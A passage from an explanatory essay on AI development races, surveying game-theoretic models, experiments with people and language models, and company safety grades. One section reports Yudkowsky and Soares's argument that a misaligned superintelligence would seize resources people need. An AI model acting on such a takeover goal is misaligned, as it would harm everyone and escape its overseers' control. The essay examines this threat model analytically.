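Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's lead over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will hold back if

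s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up could overtake with a level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it let the leader win. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise the leader's safety level to 0.8.

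This formula does not include the leader's own convictions. A leader that cared much more about safety would still have to choose 0.4, because choosing anything higher would let a less safe rival win. The outcome is therefore the same whether A or B leads, provided each would have the same lead and face the same enmity.

The risk also depends on the number of teams and what they know. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

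| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut safety. The risk figures are high partly because dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 4 instead, skill would usually decide the race, and the risk with two fully informed and fully hostile teams would fall from 67% to 23%.

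The conclusion that identity doesn't matter assumes that every team has the same enmity. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could vary but don't work out what would follow. In the derivation above, e is the runner-up's enmity towards the leader. Suppose that B's enmity towards A is 0.25 and A's enmity towards B is 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, A can maintain a safety level of 0.8, but B can maintain only 0.4. The leader's identity then matters a great deal, even if A and B care equally about safety, because A minds losing to B more than B minds losing to A.

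The model also has a fixed trade-off, in which each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If better methods halved that reduction for every team, the leader in the first example could have 0.8 units of safety instead of 0.4 for the same loss of speed. A developer that invented and published such methods would reduce the risk whether or not it led.

### More firms and reckless rivals

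*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

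When the number of firms in the market exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. Below the critical number of firms, the extra resources can let firms pursue both speed and safety, but above it they make catastrophe more likely.

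According to one result, a single firm can have some influence. If it can convince its rivals that it will go slowly and spend more on safety, they slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Such a promise is hard to make believable, since each firm would like its rivals to slow down while it hurries.

Individual convictions matter even less in an earlier model by one of the three. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each developer chooses how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology more competitive, and the loosest restraints anyone chooses determine the risk to everyone. A developer that is stricter than its most reckless rival can therefore relax to that rival's level and gain ground without adding risk. So all the developers end up equally lax, even if some care much less about winning, and the most reckless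 one determines how much restraint can last.

If that is right, safety depends heavily on which developers are competing and hardly at all on which one leads. Removing the most reckless competitor could make all the others safer. But this result holds only if the danger comes solely from the least restrained system. If each developer's system adds its own risk, a careful developer reduces the total by holding back, even when a reckless rival does not.

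The two models also differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. Polborn finds that a contest between two is typically the most dangerous, because with many rivals a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding firms makes the race riskier. The models therefore support the general claim that competition can override good intentions better than they support any particular policy on the number of AI companies.

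Gan (2026) estimates the size of the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In this model, three companies start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and compete to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If all three follow a rule limiting the computing power they devote to making AI more capable, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the benefit is much smaller.

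Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted how strongly the race rewards speed until the simulated companies chose that pace. These numbers are therefore not evidence of how strong competition really is. Even in this model, which is built around speed, the share of computing power that companies use for safety makes a substantial difference. The model fixes that share at 5%, and if every company raised it to 25%, the risk in the race would fall from 75% to 54%.

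### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

One might expect a large enough catastrophe to frighten developers into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't if everybody suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it. Two developers are each deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Let V be the prize for going first, D the loss that each suffers in a catastrophe, I the cost of deployment and π the chance that the system is safe. If the first to deploy takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

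deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

A developer may prefer to deploy a system even when it expects to lose by doing so, if a rival would otherwise deploy. Suppose the first to deploy wins a prize of 100 if the system is safe, each developer loses 1,000 if it is not, and deploying costs 10. If either developer's system has a 0.9 chance of being safe, deploying first has an expected value of 90 − 100 − 10 = −20, while letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −100.

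The expected loss from catastrophe is 100 whether or not the developer deploys, so it cancels out. Deploying is therefore better by πV − I, or 90 − 10 = 80. If the shared loss doubled to 2,000, the payoffs would be −120 for deploying and −200 for not deploying, and the difference would still be 80. Tan calls the range of prizes for which developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from about 11 to about 122, and a worse catastrophe would widen it.

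Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect peace to continue. If the same were true for AI developers, waiting would be worth about 0 instead of −100, and a developer who expected to lose 20 by going ahead would hold back.

The model's most important assumption is that the rival will certainly deploy. If the rival will instead wait if the first developer does, and waiting is worth 0 to both, neither gains by going first. With the same numbers, there are then two stable outcomes, one in which both wait and one in which both rush. Tan defends the assumption by saying the model describes a race already under way. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries deciding whether to speed up in the first place, and finds that cooperation becomes more stable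 once the perceived risk exceeds the advantage of being first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, likewise find that at high risk each firm would stop if and only if its rival did, so both stopping and both continuing are stable outcomes. They cite remarks from January 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei, who both said they would favour slowing down if everyone else did too. Amodei added that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. The structure of the race alone doesn't determine which outcome occurs. That may depend on whether the developers trust each other, which some pairs will find easier than others.

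For the risk of catastrophe to cancel out, holding back must also have no effect on how safe the rival's system is. Suppose a rival under less pressure tested for longer and raised the chance that its system was safe from 0.9 to 0.98. The expected loss from letting it deploy would then be 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, the same as from deploying first. Any further improvement would make waiting the better choice.

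Tan's third assumption is that the winner takes the whole prize. If the runner-up kept half of the prize, deploying first would be worth 45 − 100 − 10 = −65 and letting the rival deploy would be worth 45 − 100 = −55. With these numbers, the incentive to go first disappears once the runner-up can expect more than about 44% of the prize.

People disagree about how close AGI would be to a winner-takes-all prize. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, wrote in 2024 that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) ran thousands of simulations of two competing economies. In some, imitation and slow investment let the follower catch up. In others, a modest early lead grew into lasting dominance, sometimes without any AI improving itself, because wide use of the technology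 produced data and money for further progress. The outcome depended on quantities that nobody can yet measure well. Today's leaders win far less than the whole prize, since rivals often match a new model within months.

Developers could also agree to a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* reports that, in an existing model of an AI race, such an agreement can in theory guarantee full safety and leave every firm better off, if the firms sign before a clear leader emerges.

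A government could instead impose a cost on the deployer alone, and that cost would not cancel out. In the example, a penalty of 800 for deploying a system that turns out to be unsafe would have an expected cost of 80 and wipe out the advantage of going first. Nobody could collect the penalty after a true catastrophe, so Tan suggests requiring developers to deposit money beforehand, which they would lose if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Both remedies fit structural determinism fairly well because they change the rules for every developer instead of putting a better developer in the lead.

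### Believing that one is the safer developer

So far both developers have had the same chance of deploying safely. Tan also considers a developer that believes its own chance is 0.9 and its rival's is 0.8. Deploying first is still worth −20, but letting the rival deploy is now worth −0.2 × 1,000 = −200. The gain from deploying first rises from 80 to 180.

The extra 100, which Tan calls the saviour premium, is the shared loss multiplied by the difference in safety, 1,000 × (0.9 − 0.8). The shared loss no longer cancels out, and it now gives developers a reason to hurry. If it doubled, the gain from going first would rise to 280. The developers most afraid of catastrophe would then have the strongest reason to race, provided they trusted themselves more than their rivals. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

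The belief can have this effect even if it is false. Two developers with identical chances of 0.9 could each think the other's was 0.8, and each would then expect a gain of 180 when the real gain was 80. Karnofsky's worry that people are overconfident about who the good guys are applies here.

Even a correct belief that one developer is safer can make things worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a rush the chance of catastrophe is 10% if A leads and 20% if B leads. If A's efforts to stay ahead lead both to deploy early, those chances might rise to 25% and 35%. A's win would then carry a higher risk than B's lead would have without a rush, even though A is safer than B at any given speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar case, arguing that people overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well.

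This part of Tan's model shows that people's answers to the question "who should lead?" can affect the outcome. It allows the developers to differ in how safe they are, so it is not an argument for structural determinism.

### If nobody can control the system

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that no developer using anything like present methods could control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at almost every mental task. On their view, the outcome would be the same whoever leads, even if developers were not racing each other.

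Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make modern AI. Training adjusts an enormous collection of numbers until the system behaves well by some measure, but nobody writes in its goals or can read the numbers well enough to know what it will pursue in new circumstances. They compare this to evolution, which selected human beings for having descendants and produced people who use contraception. They argue that a superintelligence with goals even slightly different from ours would have reasons to take control of resources that people need, and would be capable of doing so. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first serious failure here would leave nobody to try again.

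If all this is correct, replacing a careless leader with a careful one changes very little. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to stop everyone from building such systems, and don't recommend backing the best company.

The conclusion follows only if the problem is extremely hard, not just hard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful leader would succeed 1% of the time and a careless one 0.5% of the time. The leader's identity would then change the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. If the problem were easy, the figures might be 99% and 97%, a difference of only two points. But if the problem were moderately hard, they might be 70% and 40%, a difference of 30 points. So the leader's identity matters most in this middle range, which is hard to rule out because the experts in the survey Karnofsky cited disagreed so widely.

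Tests of current models can't settle the matter, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect methods that work on weaker systems to fail on one that can outwit its developers. Optimists can reply that AI may improve gradually enough for developers to find and fix many smaller failures first, and that AI can help with the research. Gan's model rests on the fairly optimistic assumption that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. A careful leader's delay is valuable largely because developers learn from that research. If they learned nothing about control, slowing down could even add to the danger by making people live with unsafe systems for longer.

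The argument also applies only to present methods. A leader might use its position to look for different ones, or refuse to build the system at all. Some leaders are more likely to refuse than others. If the next company went ahead, a refusal would only delay the system, but the delay might give governments time to act.

The two routes to determinism are also hard to reconcile. In Tan's model, deploying first is worthwhile only if πV is greater than I, where π is the chance of safety, V is the prize and I is the cost. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 10, the chance of safety has to be above 10%. A developer that accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would put that chance near zero, and so would have no reason to race. If the problem were that hard, competition could still drive everyone to disaster, but only because the developers failed to realise it or cared about something besides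 the prize. The outcome would then depend heavily on what the people in charge believe.

### Imitation and selection

In the models described so far, developers calculate the consequences of their choices. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) shows that unsafe conduct can also spread if developers simply copy whoever does better. In its simulations, developers compete in pairs, and those that skip precautions work faster but risk losing everything in a disaster.

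Suppose two developers race for a prize of 100, and skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. The payoff is measured per unit of time, so finishing faster makes the prize worth 150. But a developer that skips precautions has a 60% chance of losing it all. The expected payoffs, leaving out small earnings along the way, are as follows:

| | Payoff to the first developer | Payoff to the second developer |
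|---|---|---|
| Both are safe | 50 | 50 |
| The first is unsafe, the second safe | 60 | 0 |
| Both are unsafe | 30 | 30 |

Both developers would prefer everyone to act safely. But an unsafe developer does better than a safe one when they compete, so others copy it until nearly everyone is unsafe. Han and colleagues find the same outcome at this speed whenever the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, developers are better off if they all take the risk, and above it, safe conduct spreads on its own.

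The trap depends on the prize being close. If the race is long, what developers earn along the way matters more than the final prize, and safe developers do better over a wider range of risks. The trap also depends on the table's assumption that the safe developer gets nothing even when its unsafe rival fails. If the safe developer could win the prize after a rival's accident, its expected payoff against an unsafe rival would be 0.6 × 100 = 60, twice what it would get by being unsafe as well. It is therefore crucial whether a reckless company's accident only removes that company, as a badly behaved chatbot might, or destroys the whole market, as a catastrophe would.

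Selection can have a similar effect even if no developer changes its behaviour. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it is faster and easier to develop AGI without regard for safety, so developers willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. A company that kept to its principles would fall behind. It would then matter somewhat less what a careful developer would do in the lead, because careful developers would rarely lead for long.

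Selection is weaker when other things determine who wins. If the most careful company also has the best researchers or the most computing power, it may stay in front despite its precautions, just as skill usually decides the race in the Armstrong model when capabilities vary widely. Customers may also prefer a reliable product. Finally, selection works on a population of firms over many rounds of competition, and there are only a few leading AI companies.

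### When technology seems to follow its own course

In a 2015 article, the political scientist Allan Dafoe examined technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Historians who study an invention closely usually find that people argued over it and could have chosen differently. Dafoe argued that both views can be right, depending mainly on the scale at which one looks. People in any one place may have real choices, but military and economic competition limits which of those choices survive. A society that rejects a powerful technology may fall behind its neighbours and be conquered, or adopt the technology later to avoid that, so over a long enough period the technology seems to have been unstoppable.

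Japan's Tokugawa rulers, for example, tightly restricted firearms and foreign contact for more than two centuries. They could do this because they had little competition at home or from abroad. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades a new government had built railways, a modern navy and a conscript army. The restrictions were a real choice with large effects on the people who lived under them, but they did not last once a stronger competitor appeared.

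Dafoe, who now works on AI risk at Google DeepMind, returned to technological determinism in a 2025 podcast. On this account, competition should determine more about AI when a capability gives a large advantage, rivals can see and copy it, and nobody can enforce an agreement to go without it. Even when competition makes a technology all but inevitable, it may not determine how long a company tests a particular model.

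Such short-term decisions can matter because competition can't undo a catastrophe, whereas in markets a badly run company often loses customers and a better one replaces it. Gan's scenario assumes that three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month race. If anything like that is true, the outcome may depend on decisions that a few people make in one or two companies, long before competition could correct them.

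## When does a leader have room to choose safety?

A leading developer may have more freedom to choose safety at some times than at others. On a conditional view, the structure of the race limits how much safety the leader can choose without being overtaken, and the leader decides how much of that to use. In the Armstrong model, for example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 allowed a safety level of up to 0.4. A leader that feared disaster would choose 0.4 and leave a 60% chance of it, while one that thought the danger exaggerated might choose 0.1 and leave a 90% chance. Putting the cautious leader in front would lower the chance of disaster by 30 percentage points, but neither leader could get it below 60% without letting a rival overtake.

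*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) says that in races with no finish line, where companies compete indefinitely to stay ahead, the leader has less reason to trade safety for speed when its lead is larger. But a larger lead is also worth more, so the leader may be less willing to give it up.

### Waiting for safety to catch up

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies that care only about profit would voluntarily slow down. It came out in September, the month Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

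Each company in the model chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability grows at that speed. The capability frontier is the leading company's capability. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time, at a rate called the hazard, which rises with the distance between frontier and threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

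In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks as its rival's grows, at a smaller rate β. They compare two patterns. In the racing pattern, both companies always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a company that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then stops until either safety or its rival has caught up. Once the companies are level and safety has caught up, both move along the threshold at speed g, with no risk.

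If both companies slow from full speed to g, each loses profit growth of (1 − g)α because its own capability grows more slowly, but gets back (1 − g)β because its rival's does too. In return they avoid the risk of disaster. Pacing is therefore possible if

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The hazard rises over the course of the race, and the effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would give the race the same value. A company that slows down alone loses the full (1 − g)α because its rival keeps going, so it will slow down against a rival that never does only if the effective hazard is higher than that loss. The two cutoffs create three regions.

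| Effective hazard | Example with g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 | Which patterns are stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the effective hazard is 0.9 and the companies discount future profits at a rate of r = 3. If the companies start level at the threshold, pacing forever is worth 0.4 times each company's current rate of profit (1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5), while racing forever is worth about 0.345 times that rate (1/(r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1/2.9), so both would prefer to pace. But if one has a small lead of 0.1, whether it gains by slowing down depends on what its rival does after catching up.

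| What the leader does | What the rival does after drawing level | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing | Never draws level | 0.345 |
| Slows to speed g | Slows too | 0.370 |
| Slows to speed g, then races again | Keeps racing | 0.340 |

(The 0.370 follows from the model's formulas. The other two values are in the paper.)

A greater danger makes restraint easier in this model, but it didn't affect the incentive to deploy in Tan's basic model. Tan assumed that the rival would certainly go ahead, so holding back couldn't prevent a disaster. Here the risk depends only on the frontier, which the leader controls until its rival catches up. Even if the rival has no interest in safety, a leader that slows to speed g at the threshold can keep everyone safe for a period equal to its lead divided by 1 − g, after which the outcome depends on the rival.

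A larger lead allows a longer safe period but makes the leader less willing to use it. In the example, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead would do better to keep racing than to wait at the threshold, even if it knew that its rival would then slow down too. It would lose its whole lead by waiting, and the benefits of pacing together would come later. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a larger lead makes the leader safer, because a team only has to finish first and gains nothing from winning by a wide margin. Which model fits AI better depends on whether a developer's income rises steadily with its lead over the next company or comes mostly from being first.

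A leader can also lose the room to choose safety. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, a pause means a long wait with much of the danger still present, so both companies prefer to race. Faster safety research and greater patience about future profits both widen the range of hazards in which pacing is possible. But if the hazard rises slowly enough with distance above the threshold, racing remains stable however fast safety advances.

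### Could the leader's identity decide between racing and pacing?

Where both patterns are stable, the companies' expectations of each other determine which one occurs. The model doesn't include a source for those expectations. Its two companies are identical, so it can't show directly whether it matters which one leads.

One can extend the example by letting the leader be unsure about its rival. Slowing down then pays if the leader sees more than about a 17% chance that the rival will slow down too after drawing level. Company A might think this of B when B would not think it of A. The identity of the runner-up would then matter as much as the leader's, because what counts is whether this leader trusts this rival. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies to cooperate on safety:

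- high trust between them
- large shared gains from cooperation
- little to lose if a rival doesn't reciprocate
- little to gain from exploiting a rival's restraint
- large shared losses if nobody cooperates

Apart from trust, these depend mainly on markets, technology and law, though a company's owners can affect how much it stands to lose.

A leader's values could also determine whether companies race or pace. The companies in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if they also counted the harm to everyone else. A leader that minds that harm as much as losing its own profits will act as if the hazard were twice as high. If the true hazard is 0.6, two companies that care only about profit could end up either racing or pacing. But this leader treats the hazard as 1.2, which is above the upper cutoff of 1, so it slows down even if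 it expects its rival to race. The rival can then slow down too, and it earns more if both pace than if both race, so one company's values can move both from racing to pacing.

A leader that believed the danger was twice as great would behave the same way, and people who work on AI risk disagree by far more than a factor of two. If the true hazard were 0.4, the rival would keep racing whatever the leader did. This leader would treat the hazard as 0.8, which is still below the upper cutoff, so it would keep racing too. At a hazard above 1, any leader would slow down. So the leader's identity matters most at intermediate levels of danger, as it did at intermediate levels of technical difficulty. But a law or a public agreement could create the same expectations no matter who was ahead.

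### Capability that rivals can't see

In the analysis so far, each company can see the other's capability and respond at once, which isn't possible with unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh later assume that a new model affects profits and risk, and becomes visible to the rival, only after a fixed delay, L. A company that secretly speeds up from g to full speed gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can notice. The rival can then race as well, but it can't undo that lead. Cheating is therefore more tempting when the delay is longer.

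Pacing fails however short the delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, it can survive delays only up to a certain limit. Suppose the hazard jumps to 0.9 as soon as the frontier passes the threshold and stays at that level, with the other numbers as before. The limit is then about 0.61 units of the model's time, and a cheat would have a hidden lead of about 0.3 after a delay that long.

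Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They could do this by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, follow their internal work. A leader can make this commitment itself, which gives it some influence over how much room it has to choose safety. But it also needs to see what its rival is doing, because if only the leader is open, the rival can still cheat without being detected.

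### People in a small AI race

Real decision-makers may not weigh these payoffs as the model's companies do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Each round also paid the player a small amount:

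| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it. But a winner could lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers always kept their small earnings.

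In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe can each expect a payoff of 59, and two who always choose Unsafe can each expect about 27. But each player has an incentive to get slightly ahead. A player who chooses Unsafe just once, against a rival who never does, wins the whole prize with less than a 7% chance of losing it, and can expect about 103.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60%. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among gambles, didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe. After seeing the first results, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe somewhat more often.

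When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would do so were about 1.8 times as high (a logistic regression coefficient of about 0.6). Someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would now do so about 65% of the time. This fits a model in which players race or hold back depending on what they expect the rival to do. But the researchers had planned in advance to use a method that allows for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout. With that method, the coefficient fell to about 0.3 and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs that had settled into a shared habit.

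Falling behind also seemed to encourage Unsafe choices, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round when both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed among players who had themselves just chosen Unsafe. Position was also not random, because players got ahead largely by choosing Unsafe.

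Participants also seemed to differ from one another in lasting ways. Those who chose Unsafe in the first round, before they could react to anyone, had about 24% higher odds of choosing it later, after adjusting for the rival's moves and the state of the race. That estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect is smaller than that of the rival's last move, but it suggests that players in the same position don't all behave alike. Together, the measured factors predicted individual choices only slightly better than a model without them.

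In the experiment, strangers played a few rounds for one small prize, which is very different from a contest between AI companies. A company has boards, customers and regulators, and its managers can talk to their rivals. Unsafe endangered only the player who chose it, so the game can't show how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone. Every participant also had a rival, and Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the risk, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without competition.

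### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the game with language models as the players. They measured how often each model chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human participants | 56% |
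| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

(A seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two from Google.)

Every model played under the same rules and payoffs, so the structure of the game did not determine how they played. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, but it was almost no help in predicting GPT-5-nano's choices, which depended more on its position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time, whatever its position.

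A sentence or two of instructions could outweigh these differences between models. Pham and colleagues varied whether they told a model that its company's executive was cautious or risk-loving. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When the researchers tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They describe their findings as exploratory. The experiment is evidence that different players can respond differently to the same race, but it is only weak evidence of how the companies that built the models would behave.

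### Scientists racing to publish

Better evidence on real organisations comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in a public database that scores every structure on standard quality measures. Hill and Stein (2025) used those scores in *Race to the Bottom* to test whether competition makes scientists careless.

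They first used facts that scientists would have known before starting to estimate each protein's scientific potential, measured by how many citations its structure was likely to attract. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. Teams were 60% more likely to race each other on the high-potential proteins. Scientists finished these structures more than two months sooner, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

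The quality gap shrank by only about a tenth when Hill and Stein accounted for each protein's size and complexity, which suggests that it doesn't arise mainly because important proteins are harder to work out. It also didn't arise because careless scientists chose the most important proteins, since the same lead scientist tended to do worse work on high-potential proteins than on others.

Structural-genomics groups offer the most useful comparison for the question of identity. These publicly funded teams aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and they care less about being first. They published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, compared with more than four-fifths for other teams. The two kinds of team did work of similar quality on low-potential proteins, where there was little competition. On high-potential proteins, quality was lower by about 0.65 standard deviations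 among ordinary teams but by only about 0.25 among structural-genomics groups. The structural-genomics groups also spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, while ordinary teams spent less time on them.

Competition therefore revealed a difference between the teams that was almost invisible when nobody was racing, rather than forcing everyone to behave alike. If the same is true of AI developers, their conduct in calm periods may be a poor guide to how they would differ under pressure.

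The groups' proteins were somewhat simpler on average, and scientists were not randomly assigned to one kind of team or the other. But Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly assigned how much competition each scientist was told to imagine. Among 309 structural biologists, those who imagined they probably had no rival expected a project to take 17 months, and those who imagined a likely rival expected it to take 11. The second group planned only slightly fewer precautions, scoring about 3% lower on an index of six, although the drop was 5 to 10% for the most substantial ones, such as repeating key experiments. Scientists may overstate how careful they would be when answering a hypothetical question, so the true effect on care could be larger.

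Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

The structural-genomics groups were free to put less weight on being first because their funding didn't depend on it. An AI company that has to raise billions from investors has less of this freedom. A publicly funded developer, or one whose owners would accept second place, would have more but would also find it harder to become the leader.

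## Do AI developers differ in safety practice and in how their models behave?

Which AI developer leads matters for safety mainly if developers take different precautions or build models that behave differently. Developers do differ, but how much depends on the measure and the companies compared. Differences among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google matter most because these three are the main contenders for the lead.

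### Grades for safety practice

The broadest comparison of safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains, such as how a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best, on the American scale where an A is worth 4, a C 2 and an F 0. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

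| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
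| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The scores span more than two full grades, but the three main contenders are within 0.65 points of each other. If Google replaced Anthropic as the leading developer, the leader's score would fall by about two-thirds of a grade, compared with two grades if xAI did.

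The three contenders also differ least in the areas most relevant to catastrophic risk. All three got a C+ for risk assessment and a D or D+ for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Their grades differ most for governance. One reviewer objected to companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when they barely differ on the largest risks. None of the nine companies had run trials to measure how much its flagship model would help people cause serious harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

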